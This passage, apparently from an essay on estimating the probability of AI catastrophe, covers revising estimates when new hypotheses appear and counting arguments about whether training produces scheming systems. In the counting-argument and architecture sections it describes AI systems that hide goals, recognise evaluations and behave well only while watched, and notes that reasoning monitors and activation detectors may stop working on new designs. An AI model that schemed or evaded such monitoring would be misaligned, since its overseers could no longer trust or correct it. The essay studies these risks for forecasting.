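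In response to the claim that a rough number is better than none, the Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, prefer cheap, reversible measures, and set thresholds for observable harm. These are good ways to act under uncertainty, but how much governments spend still depends on how serious they think the threat is.

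### What the answer could be a probability of

Nobody has measured a physical probability of AI catastrophe, and a statistical probability needs a reference class, so someone who answers "10%" can't be reporting either. The Cosmos Institute holds that every p(doom) is subjective, and that figures of 95% and 50% can both be coherent with no observation to decide between them. But humanity's survival past the deadline would help decide between them. Someone who said 95% gave survival a probability of 5%, and someone who said 50% gave it 50%, so survival would favour the 50% figure by 10 to 1. That evidence would come too late to be useful, and if humanity did not survive, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

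The answers are also hard to call subjective probabilities. Subjective probabilities only have to be coherent, but a person's answers are incoherent if they give a far lower figure in odds than in percentages, or a higher figure for a narrower event than for a broader one that includes it. The evidence for both effects comes from comparing different groups, so it doesn't show that any one person contradicted themselves. It does suggest that many respondents had no settled degree of belief before they heard the question and formed one that depended on its wording.

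Participants in the tournament wrote out reasons for their estimates and tried to change each other's, which makes sense only if some estimates are better supported than others. They seem to have been trying to report epistemic probabilities, not just their own degrees of belief. The request for a 90% interval in Kauk's study also makes more sense if the estimates are epistemic probabilities. Someone can be unsure how far the evidence supports a hypothesis, but it is odd to be only 90% sure that one's own degree of belief lies between 3% and 20%. Language models' estimates are harder to interpret because, as Kauk notes, their outputs are not beliefs.

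A survey that collects only a percentage doesn't record which hypotheses the respondent considered or how much probability they left for hypotheses they didn't consider. An interviewer can recover some of this information by asking the same person for an estimate in percentages and in odds, with and without a list of routes to catastrophe, and for the chance of survival as well as the chance of extinction. If the answers range from 0.01% to 10%, that range represents the person's view better than their first answer does.

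## Revising the estimate when a new hypothesis appears

People may raise their estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe after reading about a route to it that they had never considered. Philosophers call coming to consider a new hypothesis awareness growth. It differs from ordinary learning from evidence because these readers have observed nothing new about AI. Anyone who keeps such an estimate up to date will experience awareness growth repeatedly, so they need a rule for how much to revise the estimate each time.

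Bayes' theorem alone doesn't provide a way to revise the estimate when a new hypothesis appears. If the probabilities of the listed hypotheses already add up to 1, a hypothesis that turns up later can only get a probability of 0. No evidence can then raise it, as Romanovskiy (2022) points out in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*. A logically omniscient reasoner would never have this problem.

### Splitting the remainder

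*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) contains the most detailed proposal. In its main example, a food inspector tests dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. The inspector tests five dishes, and all five test strips turn positive. The probability of this result is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one. With equal priors, carelessness is now over three million times as probable as care. But the result was very improbable either way, and the inspector thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test strips are contaminated and would turn positive on anything.

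To make room for unlisted hypotheses, Wenmackers and Romeijn treat each hypothesis as a set of probability assignments to the possible evidence. "The kitchen is careful" contains one assignment, in which each dish independently has a 1% chance of being infected. A vaguer hypothesis, such as "the infection rate is between 10% and 30%", contains many. The remainder contains every assignment that no listed hypothesis covers, including those in which one dish's result depends on another's. Nobody knows how to weight these assignments, so the remainder has no definite likelihood.

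Stating a new hypothesis takes some assignments out of the remainder and leaves a smaller one. If the old remainder had a prior of τ and the new one has a prior of τ′, then

τ = P(new hypothesis) + τ′.

The new hypothesis gets its prior entirely from the remainder, so the old hypotheses keep their priors and the ratios between them.

The inspector can then apply the old evidence to the new hypothesis by giving it the prior it would have had before the first test, working out how probable it made the five positive results, and applying Bayes' theorem. If the strips are contaminated, the five positive results were certain. With equal priors for all three hypotheses, contamination ends up 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even with a prior of 1%, and the other 99% divided equally between the two kitchen hypotheses, its probability rises to about 98%. The inspector gathered no evidence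 after the fifth strip, but the five results now support a hypothesis the inspector had not thought of when they came in. As in Climenhaga's urn example, the inspector has to judge the likelihood as though the results were still unknown.

Wenmackers and Romeijn find the vocal version of this framework, which keeps τ in every formula, cumbersome. In the silent version, which leaves the remainder out, a new hypothesis with weight w scales down the others:

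P(H | new list) = (1 − w) × P(H | old list).

Both versions keep the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities the same, but the silent version lets the estimator choose w directly, without having to check the new hypothesis against the old evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a hybrid, in which the estimator leaves out the remainder during routine updating and brings it back when someone proposes a new hypothesis.

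### From 5% to 9.5%

Suppose an estimator lists two hypotheses about what advanced AI systems learn in training. On the first, they learn the goals that developers intend, and the chance of catastrophe is 2%. On the second, they learn to please whoever rates their work, and the chance is 10%. The estimator gives these hypotheses weights of 0.625 and 0.375 and has no explicit remainder, so the estimate is

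0.625 × 2% + 0.375 × 10% = 5%.

A colleague then suggests that systems might learn some unrelated goal and hide it. The estimator gives this hypothesis a weight of 0.1 and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The old weights shrink to 0.5625 and 0.3375, which are still in the ratio 5 to 3, and the estimate becomes

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%.

The epistemic probability of catastrophe has almost doubled without any new observation. The logical probability has not changed, because a reasoner who missed nothing would have considered the third hypothesis from the start.

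The estimate changes by w × (c − old estimate), where c is the chance of catastrophe on the new hypothesis. Here the change is 0.1 × 45, or 4.5 percentage points. A new hypothesis lowers the estimate whenever c is below the old estimate. If the colleague had instead suggested an equally weighted reason why catastrophe was impossible, the estimate would have fallen from 5% to 4.5%.

The result is different if the estimator included a remainder from the start. Suppose they gave it a weight of 0.2 and a 30% chance of catastrophe, and divided the other 0.8 in the same 5 to 3 ratio. The 0.1 for the hidden-goal hypothesis now comes from the remainder.

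| Hypothesis | Chance of catastrophe | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goals | 2% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pleasing raters | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hidden goal | 50% | in the remainder | 0.1 |
| Remainder | 30% before, 10% after | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Overall estimate | | 10% | 10% |

The total estimate stays at 10%. The 30% for the old remainder was an average over everything in it, so if half of it turns out to have a 50% chance of catastrophe, the other half must have a 10% chance. An estimator who thinks 10% is too low for that half may raise it, which also raises the total, but they have then changed their mind about the remainder as well as adding a hypothesis to the list.

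A new hypothesis sometimes makes it necessary to raise the total estimate. If the original remainder had a 20% chance of catastrophe, the first estimate would have been 8%. The hidden-goal hypothesis alone then contributes 5 percentage points and the two older hypotheses contribute 4, so the total is at least 9%. The rest of the remainder cannot lower that total, so the original 20% was too low.

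The estimator must also be clear about whether the weight of 0.1 already takes the old evidence into account. Suppose the results of past experiments were three times as probable under the hidden-goal hypothesis as under the two older ones taken together. If 0.1 is the weight before counting those results, the weight afterwards is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 0.25, and the estimate is about 16%. If the experiments inspired the colleague's suggestion and the estimator chose 0.1 with them in mind, multiplying by three counts the same evidence twice.

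### When the old ratios should change

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, reach a similar rule by deriving a person's beliefs from their preferences between actions. Roughly, someone who prefers a bet on the first hypothesis to a bet on the second, where both bets are off if neither is true, should not change that preference just because a third hypothesis has appeared. The probability ratios between the old possibilities therefore stay the same. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine and who have beliefs about how likely such a discovery is. Assigning a probability to such a discovery is close to assigning one to the remainder, the possibilities not yet listed.

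Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that keeping the ratios is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, a cinema will show either a French or a German film tonight, and you think German is twice as likely. You then realise that the film's language might be easy or difficult. You already know that the cinema avoids difficult films, and that a quarter of its German options and three quarters of its French ones are easy. The easy German films have a weight of 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/6, and the easy French ones 1/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, so French is now more likely by 3 to 2. You knew these facts all along, but they didn't affect your estimate until you distinguished easy films from difficult ones.

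The same thing can happen to the two original hypotheses about AI. Suppose developers ran a test in which they tried to make systems believe nobody was rating them, and the systems behaved well. The estimator gave this result a probability of 0.9 if systems learn the intended goals and 0.3 if they learn to please raters, so the result favoured the first hypothesis by 3:1. Later the estimator realises that systems might recognise such a test. If half of the rater-pleasing systems would recognise it and then behave well with a probability of 0.9, while the other half keep the probability of 0.3, the likelihood on the second hypothesis is 0.6, and the test favours the first by only 1.5:1. The ratio of the weights drops from 5:3 to 5:6, and the estimate rises from 5% to 6.4% before anyone adds a third hypothesis.

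Steele and Stefánsson conclude that awareness growth replaces the old set of possibilities with a new one, in which even familiar propositions may relate to each other differently. They therefore see no general way to separate the beliefs that a new idea affects from those it doesn't. They still accept a restricted ratio rule, which applies to two hypotheses if the new possibilities are incompatible with both, or if learning that one of the new possibilities was true would leave the ratio of the hypotheses' probabilities unchanged.

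Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction will work, using two cases with the same structure. In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. The unrestricted rule fails because "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had the same probability and so must stay equal, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. The restricted rule does better, since it keeps Bob and the landlord equal, at say 0.4 each, and gives the other tenant 0.2. The probability that a tenant is singing rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which seems right.

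In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and the lion had equal probabilities, and both are incompatible with Stonehenge, so the restricted rule keeps them equal. But then giving Stonehenge any probability lowers the probability of heads below 1/2, which is absurd for a fair coin. Stonehenge should take its probability from the lion alone.

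The two cases differ in where the original probability came from. You gave tails 1/2 because the coin was fair, whatever the picture on it, but you gave "a tenant" 1/2 only because you could think of just one tenant. An estimator who finds a new way for developers to lose control of AI has to work out which case applies. Suppose they gave loss of control a probability of 20% and had imagined only deception as the route. If the 20% came from a general judgement about how often people lose control of new technologies, it should stay at 20%, and the new route should take its share from deception. If it came from thinking about deception alone, the new route adds to the total. Giving the new route 5% and scaling down the earlier probabilities to make room lowers deception to 19% and raises the total to 24%.

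Other philosophers have tried to save part of the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process into two stages, first working out how the new possibility fits among the old ones and then assigning probabilities. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. Romanovskiy accepts that the ratio rule has exceptions but thinks it can be one step in a wider procedure. That seems right. Keeping the old ratios is a reasonable default, and an estimator who departs from it should be able to name the old fact that the new idea made relevant, or the category whose total they hold fixed.

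### Whether a remainder is enough

These proposals all modify standard Bayesian reasoning, if only by adding a rule. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) replies that the standard version can accommodate awareness growth as long as it includes a remainder. Her example is someone who receives a wrapped book and thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems. They have never heard of short stories, but they can still consider "something else". When they learn about short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". Learning that poems can be in prose or in verse splits "poems" in the same way, and nobody thinks that this requires a new theory of probability. In both cases, the person learns to distinguish possibilities they had lumped together.

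De Canson argues, against the usual objection, that we can give the remainder a probability without knowing what is in it, because we can know useful things about a hypothesis without knowing its content. If the book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, it may well be more likely to be "something else" than a novel or poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed has reason to expect that the true theory is one nobody has stated. Ordinary hypotheses can also be hard to assess. Someone with no training in physics who hears the names of two rival theories understands neither any better than "some other theory". Difficulty is therefore a matter of degree, and if it prevented us from assigning a probability to the remainder, it would also prevent us from assigning one to many hypotheses people want to reason about.

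She also argues that the remainder is part of considering the listed hypotheses at all, not a device for coping with future surprises. Anyone who considers whether a claim is true must also consider whether it is false, and "none of the listed hypotheses is true" is the denial of "one of them is true". An estimator who leaves out the remainder is not being neutral, because the probabilities of the listed hypotheses then add up to 1.

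De Canson argues persuasively that the remainder belongs in the calculation, and the record of reactor studies is an example of the indirect evidence she has in mind. But she explains how to represent a new hypothesis, not how much of the remainder it should take. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, finds that arguments which all support the same rule for responding to evidence do not settle that question as neatly. De Canson also concedes that a person may wrongly believe their list is complete, and so have no remainder to split. She treats this as a case of an older problem, which is that standard Bayesian reasoning requires people to see every logical relation between propositions. This is a fair defence of the theory, but estimators can easily mistake an incomplete list for a complete one.

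Her approach suggests a way to handle Mahtani's coin. If you allow for "tails, with some other picture" from the start, the probability you give to Stonehenge comes out of that category, and heads stays at 1/2. For a catastrophe estimate, this means giving each broad category its own remainder, such as "loss of control in some other way", in addition to the remainder for the whole list.

### Adding hypotheses without end

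A rule for adding hypotheses should not prevent the estimator from eventually learning the truth. If the true hypothesis is on the list and people eventually stop proposing others, the estimator's predictions will, with probability 1, approach the correct ones as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that if the proposals never stop, every version of Wenmackers and Romeijn's framework can fail to do this, even when the true hypothesis is on the list.

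The silent version fails because it doesn't limit the weight given to a new hypothesis. For example, a process might produce a 1 nine times out of ten and a 0 otherwise. Every so often someone proposes a false hypothesis that the next result is certain to be 0, and the estimator gives it a weight of 0.2. Each time, the estimator's probability for a 0 is at least 0.2, when the correct probability is 0.1, and this error can recur forever.

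Later hypotheses must take their priors from a shrinking remainder, and the philosopher John Earman worried that these priors would eventually be too small for the hypotheses to compete. Sterkenburg and de Heide see the opposite danger, that a new hypothesis can gain too much weight because people can tailor it to fit the old data perfectly. After ten results from the same process, typically nine 1s and a 0, the true hypothesis gives that exact sequence a probability of about 0.04. A tailored hypothesis gives it a probability of 1, so a prior slightly above 1/200 gives the tailored hypothesis a weight of more than 1/10. The advantage of a perfect fit grows exponentially with the amount of data and can overcome any fixed schedule of shrinking priors.

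Sterkenburg and de Heide propose ignoring the old evidence when a new hypothesis arrives. The estimator treats the new hypothesis as if it had predicted past results exactly as well as the estimator did, so its initial weight equals the prior it took from the remainder. After that, only new results change its weight. They prove that, with this rule and a limited remainder, the estimator's predictions of the next result approach the true probabilities once the true hypothesis is on the list. It is not known whether the same holds for predictions about the distant future.

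This guarantee would delay the food inspector's conclusion. If the contamination hypothesis is given a probability of 1% when it is introduced, the first five positive results no longer count in its favour. Each further positive result multiplies the odds of contaminated strips against a careless kitchen by 5, so the inspector needs three more before contamination becomes the more probable explanation. The delay matters little when another dish is easy to order, but it matters more for AI, where the next informative result may be a serious accident. A theorem about the long run is also of limited use to someone estimating the probability of an event that can happen only once. A reasonable compromise is to count old evidence if the hypothesis predicted it without special adjustment, and to wait for new evidence if someone built the hypothesis to explain existing results.

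### Telling the two kinds of change apart

When an estimate of the risk from AI changes, readers need to know whether the change came from new evidence or a new hypothesis. If the estimator would have made the same change a year earlier, had they thought of the hypothesis then, it came from the new hypothesis. If it came from evidence, the estimator should report what was observed, when, and how likely that observation was under each hypothesis.

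A new hypothesis and new evidence often both arrive between one estimate and the next. The estimator can separate their effects by making one change at a time, but the size of each effect depends on which change comes first. Suppose the hidden-goal hypothesis joins the original two with a weight of 0.1, and a new experiment gives a result with a likelihood of 0.2 on the first original hypothesis, 0.3 on the second and 0.6 on the hidden-goal hypothesis. The estimate goes from 5% to about 15.5% in either order, provided that 0.1 is the hidden-goal hypothesis's weight before the experiment.

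| Order | After the first change | After both | Due to the list | Due to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List first | 9.5% | 15.5% | 4.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Evidence first | 5.8% | 15.5% | 9.7 points | 0.8 points |

The experiment matters so much only when the third hypothesis is on the list, so neither way of dividing the change in the estimate between the two is the true one. It is better to add the hypothesis first, because the estimator must then choose its weight before applying the new result, which reduces the risk of counting that result twice. If the result suggested the hypothesis, the estimator should admit that their effects cannot be cleanly separated.

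To revise the estimate, the estimator has to keep the old list of hypotheses, with their weights, the chance of catastrophe on each, and the date of the latest evidence. When a new hypothesis appears, they should recalculate using only the evidence up to that date, check whether the hypothesis makes any old fact newly relevant, and say whether its weight came from the remainder or from a category already on the list.

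Past revisions are evidence about the remainder. If an estimator has given the remainder the right weight and the right chance of catastrophe, new hypotheses should, on average, raise the estimate about as much as they lower it. If five additions in a row have raised it, the weight or the chance was probably too low, and the estimator should correct that without waiting for a sixth. Before doing so, they should check how people found the five. Someone who looks only for new ways AI could kill everyone will produce an upward trend however safe AI is, so the trend means little unless they have looked equally hard for reasons AI would not.

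## When the architecture is new

An estimator's existing hypotheses, likelihoods and test results all describe systems that people have already built. A new architecture, meaning a new basic design for processing information, storing it and learning, could make much of this material irrelevant. That would matter less if there were a reason to expect almost any trained system to be dangerous, whatever its design. Counting arguments are the best-known attempt to give such a reason.

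### Counting goals

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs score well. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a long series of small adjustments, each calculated from a sample of the training data. Systems with different goals can behave alike during training, so developers can't tell from a high score which goal a system has learned. The premise of a counting argument is that most goals that fit the training data are bad, and the conclusion is that the trained system probably has a bad one.

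In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examines this argument for "schemers", systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. It might come to value the coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward. Each of these goals is fairly specific. But a system that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time could also collect the coins, if it expects good behavior now to let it make paperclips later. The same is true of systems that want staples, happiness or countless other things over the long term, so there seem to be "more" schemers than other high-scoring systems.

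Carlsmith calls the inference from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer" the strict counting argument, and he doesn't rely on it. It treats SGD as equally likely to pick any high-scoring system. He compares this to guessing where someone called Bob went to eat. Suppose Bob's area has only Chinese and Mexican restaurants, with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Giving each restaurant the same probability yields a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food, while giving each cuisine the same probability yields 50%. Both figures may be far too high if Bob prefers Mexican food.

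Training might easily overcome even an enormous ratio of scheming goals to other goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and supposes that each step of SGD can at least halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would then cancel the ratio, and he understands that a large training run may take more than a million. But the halving helps only if it removes schemers in particular. If schemers and non-schemers score equally well, the score can't separate them, so some other pressure against schemers would be needed. Carlsmith thinks there may be one, because scheming takes up computation that the system could use for its task.

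Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a schemer to score well in training, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone has a strong account of why training would avoid it. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal, and worries that he may partly be deferring to people around him who take scheming seriously. In 2023 he gave a subjective probability of about 25% that the standard training methods of the time would produce a schemer, if the system was somewhat better than humans, pursued goals coherently and understood its own situation. In *Summing up "Scheming AIs"*, he asks why anyone would assume that training had produced a non-schemer.

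### Why networks do not just memorise

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. There are far more ways to memorise than to generalise, because a network that memorises its training examples can give any output on new ones, while a network that generalises has to get them right. Their example is adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every problem has over 430 million digits. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the problems and it generalised, even though a typical function that gets those 992 right gets only about 1 in 20,000 of the others right.

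Training can also find the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fail on new data, and these networks scored almost perfectly on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Their parameters were often close to those that ordinary training finds. In the same experiments, ordinary SGD reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which makes the more numerous kind of outcome more probable. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. The addition example is a good reason to distrust the count, but that isn't a reason to think the probability of scheming is low. They do offer some separate evidence for that. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have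 to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could get away with scheming. This evidence is relevant, but they don't derive the 0.1% figure from it.

Belrose and Pope also consider a narrower principle from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who allows equal probabilities only over the variables that explain the others. That might justify the count if a system had a "goal slot", a component that holds its goal and drives everything else. Belrose and Pope think this unlikely, because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separate reusable parts. In their view, a trained system has habits tied to circumstances, and people describe some of these habits as a goal. They may be right about current networks, but someone could design an architecture that includes a separate goal component.

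Defenders of counting reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings rather than functions, because SGD adjusts parameters and many settings can compute the same function. In a network whose parameters are all on-off switches, memorising a table of answers fixes most of the switches, while a compact rule for addition leaves more of them free. Each free switch doubles the number of settings that compute a function, so a function that leaves 30 more switches free has about a billion times as many settings. If we count settings, those that generalise can easily outnumber those that don't, and the comparison with memorising no longer discredits counting.

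The argument now depends on the weight of each goal as well as the number of goals. If there are 1,000 scheming functions for every non-scheming function and all have the same weight, the probability of a schemer is 99.9%. If the average non-scheming function has 10,000 times the weight of a scheming one, the probability is 1,000 / (1,000 + 10,000), or about 9%. Carlsmith accepts in a footnote that the space of goals seems to be infinite and so needs a measure, a rule for assigning weights, rather than a literal count.

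Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay disagree about what experiments already show about this measure. One cites work by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, although astronomically many strange behaviours would also have fitted the mixed levels. Another commenter answers that this system was far too simple to scheme. They argue that a more capable system could have almost any goal and still realise that it had to collect the coin to pass, so moving the coin would not reveal its goal.

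*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox, a relative of the wine-and-water puzzle, to show how probabilities depend on the choice of measure. The probability that a "random" chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole disc. The post also gives an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps hardly any would give it legs, but evolution produces legs all the time. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to build a training process that produces harmless systems as reliably.

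### Measuring what a design tends to learn

For a known architecture, researchers can measure these weights. They set a network's parameters at random, record which function it computes, and repeat. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis published an experiment of this kind in 2019, using a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 2⁷, or 128, combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Some functions turned up again and again, though the researchers would almost never have seen the same one twice if all were equally probable.

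The common functions were the simple ones. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the result as a tendency for more probable functions to have lower Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how much a string can be compressed by referring back to repeated stretches. A function that always answers "no" is about as simple as possible, while one that answers by coin flip is usually close to the maximum complexity. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) says that both theory and experiment support an exponential relation, so each additional unit of complexity divides a function's probability by roughly the same factor. This resembles the universal prior, except that the researchers found the rule by running the network instead of choosing it themselves.

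Random parameters are not trained parameters, so the next step was to compare the two. Let P(f) be the probability that random parameters compute the function f, and let S be the training data. Among the functions that fit S perfectly, Bayes' theorem gives f the probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Chris Mingard and colleagues, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), estimated this for several standard networks and datasets, then trained the same networks many times with SGD and recorded how often each function came out. The two sets of probabilities correlated closely. A tiny fraction of the functions dominated both. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of these networks' preference for simple functions, which comes from the way parameters map to functions.

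An example shows what an estimator could learn from such a measurement. Suppose that only three functions fit the training data and that researchers have sampled random parameters for two architectures.

| What the function does | Random parameters, old design | Among functions that fit, old design | Random parameters, new design | Among functions that fit, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended everywhere | 0.006 | 60% | 0.001 | 10% |
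| Makes harmless mistakes on rare inputs | 0.003 | 30% | 0.003 | 30% |
| Behaves well in training, harmfully elsewhere | 0.001 | 10% | 0.006 | 60% |

Both designs have the same data and the same functions, one in three of them harmful, but changing the design raises the probability of the harmful one from 10% to 60%. P(S) is 0.01 in each case, so drawing random parameters until they fit the data would take 100 draws on average. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* explains that this kind of blind search can succeed after surprisingly few draws when the target function is simple.

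More recent work complicates this, because the training method matters too. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes how the finite, random steps of SGD can erase structure set by the starting parameters, while a smoother process might preserve it. The effect depends on step size and batch size. The paper also lists several non-equivalent measures of simplicity, such as how rapidly a function's output varies and how complicated its geometry is. Knowing that networks are biased toward "simple" functions therefore doesn't tell us which of two goals they are more likely to learn.

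These measures can diverge, since a function can have a very short program and still be hard for a given network to learn. Parity is a good example. The task is to say whether an odd number of certain inputs are 1s, which takes only a line to describe. But if three inputs matter, knowing any two of them doesn't help predict the answer, so a network can't learn the function by first picking up partial correlations. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of how transformers and simpler networks learn noisy versions of this task, identifies the lack of partial correlations as the main obstacle for SGD.

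Even two networks that compute the same function may differ internally. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) proves this for a very small case, a two-layer network learning a linear function. From small enough starting parameters, SGD brings every neuron close to one of two directions, but how much each neuron contributes to the output depends on those starting parameters. This matters for safety tools that read a network's internal activity, since the same behaviour doesn't guarantee the same activity.

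In Swinburne's terms, the frequency with which repeated training produces a function is a statistical probability. Its proper reference class is the set of training runs with that design, data and method. The prior that an estimator takes from it is therefore a fact about the design, and they could not have derived it by logic alone without working through the design. But the experiments cover small networks and functions that researchers can write out in full. Nobody can train the largest models thousands of times to see how often each goal appears, and there is no agreed way to tell which goal a model has.

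### One judgement behind both kinds of probability

When the architecture is new, anyone estimating the probability of catastrophe, whether logical or epistemic, has to rely on a judgement of how similar the new system is to the old ones. That is an inference from this work, not a finding of any of these researchers.

On the logical side, a prior over what a trained system will do needs a measure, and the architecture supplies it, much as the reference machine does for the universal prior. Experiments have begun to show what this measure looks like for the old architecture, but nobody has run them on the new one. An estimator who doesn't want to give every possibility an equal share of the probability has to borrow the old measure, which is reasonable only if the two architectures tend to learn similar things.

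On the epistemic side, the estimator has a list of described failures, but people wrote the descriptions with older systems in mind. "The system hides its plan from anyone reading its reasoning" assumes the system writes its reasoning down. "The system learns to please its raters" assumes somebody rates its answers. If the new system reasons entirely in internal states, or learns without ratings, these hypotheses may be false or have no clear meaning. The estimator can put more weight on the remainder, but estimates of its size and danger also come from experience with earlier lists, which were about earlier systems. Reusing the old list requires the same judgement of how similar the new system is to the old ones.

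A defender of logical probability can reasonably reply that a fully specified architecture is a mathematical object. The architecture, data, training method and distribution of starting parameters together determine what share of training runs would end in a harmful function, just as the axioms of arithmetic determine whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. A logically omniscient reasoner could work out that share without training anything. So the logical probability can exist and be quite precise even if no human can find it.

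This objection correctly shows that the two kinds of probability still differ in meaning, and it explains how an estimator could reason faultlessly from similarity and still be badly wrong. But it doesn't give the estimator another way to reach a number. It is also weaker for forecasts about architectures that nobody has designed yet. The evidence then contains no specification to calculate from, so even the omniscient reasoner needs a prior over possible designs, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference machine.

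A new system can resemble older ones in some respects and differ in others, so an estimator should consider separately whether each piece of old evidence still applies to it.

| Old evidence | What it depends on | A change that could make it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of written reasoning | the system writes out the steps it relies on | reasoning in internal states |
| Detectors that read internal activity | the same internal representations | new kinds of layer, or just retraining |
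| Measured preference for simple functions | the same map from parameters to functions | a new design or training method |
| Good behaviour after release | similar abilities and opportunities | a large jump in capability |

Engineers can usually trace which parts of an aircraft a design change affects. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* points out that AI developers have no such blueprint, because a system's internal structure comes from fitting parameters to data. How large a design change looks may therefore be a poor guide to how much it alters what the system learns.

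Some departures from the standard design are already public. Most large language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each piece of text draw directly on all the earlier ones. AI21 Labs' Jamba (2024) and Nvidia's Nemotron-H (2025) replace most of these layers with ones that carry forward a running summary of the earlier text. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion (2025) starts from noise and refines whole blocks of text instead of writing from left to right. The leading companies keep the details of their best models secret, so outsiders often can't tell how much the design has changed from one release to the next.

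### What a 10% doubt does to an estimate

Suppose tests on an older system support a risk of catastrophe of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. An estimator gives a probability of 0.9 that the results carry over to a new architecture. If they don't carry over, the estimator can say only that the risk is somewhere between 0.001 and 0.2. The total has the same form as the formula for flawed arguments:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019

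at the lower end, and

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02009

at the upper end. The risk is therefore between about 0.0002 and 0.02, a range of a factor of 100, although the estimator is fairly confident that the old tests still apply. At the upper end, the tests account for less than half a percent of the total.

| Probability that the old results carry over | Lowest total risk | Highest total risk |
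|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00055 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.00019 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.00011 | 0.0021 |
| 0.999 | 0.00010 | 0.00030 |

To keep the highest total at 0.0002, the estimator would have to be 99.95% sure that the results carry over. Further tests on the old system are of little use, because even if they lowered its estimated risk tenfold, to 0.00001, the highest total would still be 0.020. Finding out whether the systems are alike, or narrowing the range of 0.001 to 0.2, would be a better use of effort.

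An estimator can test similarity by repeating old experiments on the new system. Suppose each of five independent results has a 0.95 probability of recurring if the old evidence carries over and a 0.6 probability if it doesn't. If all five recur, the odds that it carries over rise by a factor of (0.95/0.6)⁵, or about 10, from 9 to 1 to about 90 to 1. The highest total falls from 0.020 to about 0.0023. This assumes that harmless experiments are a good guide to dangerous behaviour. If the new system behaves differently only when it has a real chance to take power, all five results could recur and the estimator would have learned nothing about the risk.

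### A trend that stopped holding

Old evidence can stop applying even when nobody has announced a new architecture. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* made public the log-perplexity of the company's models, a measure of how well they predict text before developers train them for particular uses. Log-perplexity is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the text that comes next. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

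*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. More than three years of data had supported the slower trend, but a forecaster who extended it for nine months would have expected a fall of less than 0.02, whereas the faster trend gives about 0.12.

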